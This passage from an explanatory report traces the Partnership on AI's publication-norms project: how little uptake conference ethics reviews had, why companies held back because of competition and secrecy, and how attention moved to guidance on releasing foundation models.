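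Srikumar and colleagues asked conferences to study how authors respond to ethics reviews, to try more kinds of review, and to meet regularly to compare results. They suggested starting with a voluntary process, so that people could practise and would have no reason to cheat. This might help organisers who fear a backlash. But most NeurIPS authors stopped discussing consequences once they no longer had to, so a voluntary process would probably attract mainly the people who need it least.

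### How the project ended

The project on publication faded out after 2022. In November 2026 the Partnership's programme page still listed it, but the latest work on publication described there was the 2022 workshop. The project's own page was also still online, and it still described the guides for researchers as "works-in-progress". Neither page gives an end date for the work.

In its *Annual Report 2022* (2023), the Partnership on AI presented Meta's use of the white paper as one of the year's achievements and noted that the editors of *Nature Machine Intelligence* had cited the December article. By October 2023 Srikumar was the Partnership's lead for AI safety and was promoting new guidance, about releasing models. The Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists articles on that subject up to November 2024. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other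 people adapt or build products on.)

### What became of the four ideas for later?

The Partnership had also left four larger proposals for later work. Each has some equivalent in 2026, though mostly a distant one.

| Proposal in 2021 | Nearest equivalent in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A database of experts who can review risks | Ethics reviewers whom each conference recruits for itself | Conferences, laboratories and funders do not share them |
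| An advisory body for AI research | Ethics boards at individual companies | Each advises one company |
| Risk levels for research | Capability levels for models | They do not cover papers or datasets |
| Common protocols for releasing products | The Partnership's guidance on releasing models | It is voluntary |

The Partnership imagined a pool of computer security specialists, social scientists, ethicists, science fiction writers and people from affected communities who would help laboratories decide how to release risky work. It could choose suitable experts for each case and have them sign confidentiality agreements, so that companies need not fear leaks to competitors. Organisations that followed the advice might get a stamp of approval.

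A shared pool of experts would have solved a real problem, because a small laboratory cannot employ them all and a large one may not want to hear from them. But the experts would have needed pay, and the companies would have had to trust outsiders with their secrets. The 2022 workshop proposed a shared list of experts again, which suggests that nobody had built one. In 2026 the Partnership's project page still described the pool as something it envisaged.

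Company boards are a poor substitute for an advisory body for the whole field, and some have failed even within their own companies. Schuett and colleagues recount that Google closed an outside advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

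Risk levels have been adopted more, but for models rather than research. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy that sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories. The Partnership's white paper had suggested the same comparison in 2021, but Anthropic may have arrived at it independently, since biosafety levels are well known.

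### Why did so few follow?

In a 2020 job advertisement, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, posted before it wrote the white paper, the Partnership on AI named coordination problems and a lack of resources as the main obstacles to responsible publication. Both were real, but they only partly explain why more of the recommendations were not adopted.

Disagreement among researchers, which many people blamed for the limited adoption, better explains why so many NeurIPS authors wrote poor impact statements. Participants at the 2022 workshop did describe much the same divisions the Partnership had found earlier. But a few determined organisers can change a conference's rules. NeurIPS introduced its impact statement without waiting for agreement, and most authors wrote one.

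The Partnership also could not force anyone to follow its advice. This matters a great deal for companies, because no outside body controls what they publish. It matters less for conferences, because organisers can already set conditions for authors, though by the end of 2022 most had not used that power to set up an ethics review. Researchers did comply when those who controlled publication or funding, such as NeurIPS and Stanford, required them to. The Partnership's lack of power was therefore a problem mainly because most of those who could impose requirements did not do so.

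The extra work is a more convincing reason for their reluctance. Most authors seem to have written their statements quickly, so more of the work fell to organisers and reviewers. Participants in the 2022 workshop said that before the right expert could be found for each paper, somebody had to map the ethical problems that might come up, which was long and complicated work. Reviewers already had too much to do. NeurIPS is large enough to find hundreds of volunteers, but a conference with a handful of organisers may not be. The work also mainly benefits people outside the field, who neither pay for the conference nor attend it.

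The fear of losing out to less careful competitors was probably exaggerated for the biggest conferences. Researchers who dislike an ethics review can send their papers elsewhere, but submissions to NeurIPS kept growing while its ethics review was running, because researchers badly want to publish there. A less famous conference could not rely on that demand. The Partnership also worried about the pressure on researchers to publish. It imagined a talented young researcher choosing an employer with no review process because publishing everything would help with the next job, and a team finding a serious risk halfway through a project whose funder required it to publish all the results.

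Srikumar and colleagues added a lack of evidence to the reasons for low adoption, a problem that conferences could address. The studies they cited of how authors responded to the new rules all concerned NeurIPS 2020, so organisers elsewhere had little evidence that a review would do any good. Because so few conferences tried one, nobody could collect better evidence. Stanford's review and the later NeurIPS figures have since added some, although neither shows how much harm the reviews prevented.

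### Competition and secrecy

For companies, competition explains the limited adoption better than any of these factors. A company that publishes a new method helps its rivals, and one that delays a product for safety may lose customers to them. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, including a figure that the Partnership had asked authors to disclose. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

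The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper said the aim was to keep a competitive advantage. To outsiders, this looks just like the delayed release that the Partnership had suggested for dangerous research, because a laboratory can use the same committee, forms and waiting period to protect either the public or its profits.

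Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how much companies have adopted. Schuett and colleagues expected that most AI companies had policies on information too dangerous to spread, but did not publish them. They knew of one public example, from the company Conjecture. Some companies may therefore follow the Partnership's advice on internal review more closely than outsiders can tell, and others may only say that they do. Describing their review procedures publicly, as the Partnership had asked, would have revealed much less to competitors than publishing their methods, so commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for not doing so.

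### From papers to models

After 2022 attention moved from research papers to the models that companies were selling. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before Srikumar and colleagues published their article about conferences. The launch cannot explain the low uptake they described, which came earlier, but it probably helps explain why the Partnership did not make a second serious attempt. Governments and the public now wanted to know whether a product used by millions of people was safe, and they could not have learned that from better impact statements at NeurIPS.

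The Partnership had partly foreseen this. It wrote in 2021 that AI often has no clear line between publishing research and releasing a product, and it compared the industry unfavourably with aviation, which has established safety standards and ways of holding people to account. In October 2023 it released guidance for companies that build foundation models. It sorted models by capability and by type of release, such as open or restricted, and said the field had not previously agreed on these categories. In 2024 its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* extended the advice to people who adapt models, websites that host them and developers who build applications with them.

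The expanded version deals with a problem the white paper had hardly touched. Once a company publishes a model's weights, many other people affect what happens next. For example, a hosting service can remove a dangerous version.

In 2023 the UK government also asked companies directly to publish their AI safety policies, and released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* alongside the request. This put more pressure on companies than a recommendation from the Partnership, though it was still voluntary.

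Several of the white paper's ideas reappear in this newer work. Schuett and colleagues proposed that a company's ethics board could examine models and publications before release, order an outside audit, or hire a "red team" to look for ways to misuse a system. A board with enough power could delay or veto a release. They also suggested that the board could protect employees who report misconduct, which goes further than the Partnership's advice to commend people who raise problems.

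Schuett and colleagues also recommended giving customers access to powerful models through an interface, so that the company could check who they were and cut them off if necessary. They mentioned staged release too, which they traced to OpenAI's work on GPT-2. The white paper was one of many places where a company could have found these ideas by 2023, and some companies had used them before it existed, so the resemblance is not evidence of its influence.

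Models are easier to review than papers in that a tester can ask a finished model for help with a cyberattack and see what it does, whereas a paper's reviewer has to imagine what somebody might build from it. A company also has fewer models to check than NeurIPS has papers. But testing begins after the company has spent most of the money, and guests at the Partnership's 2019 dinner thought projects were hardest to stop at that point.

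The newer rules also miss a lot of research because they concentrate on large general-purpose models. They would probably not apply to the university group with the face-swapping model. No company safety team would see the model, and the group could put the paper, code and weights online the same afternoon.
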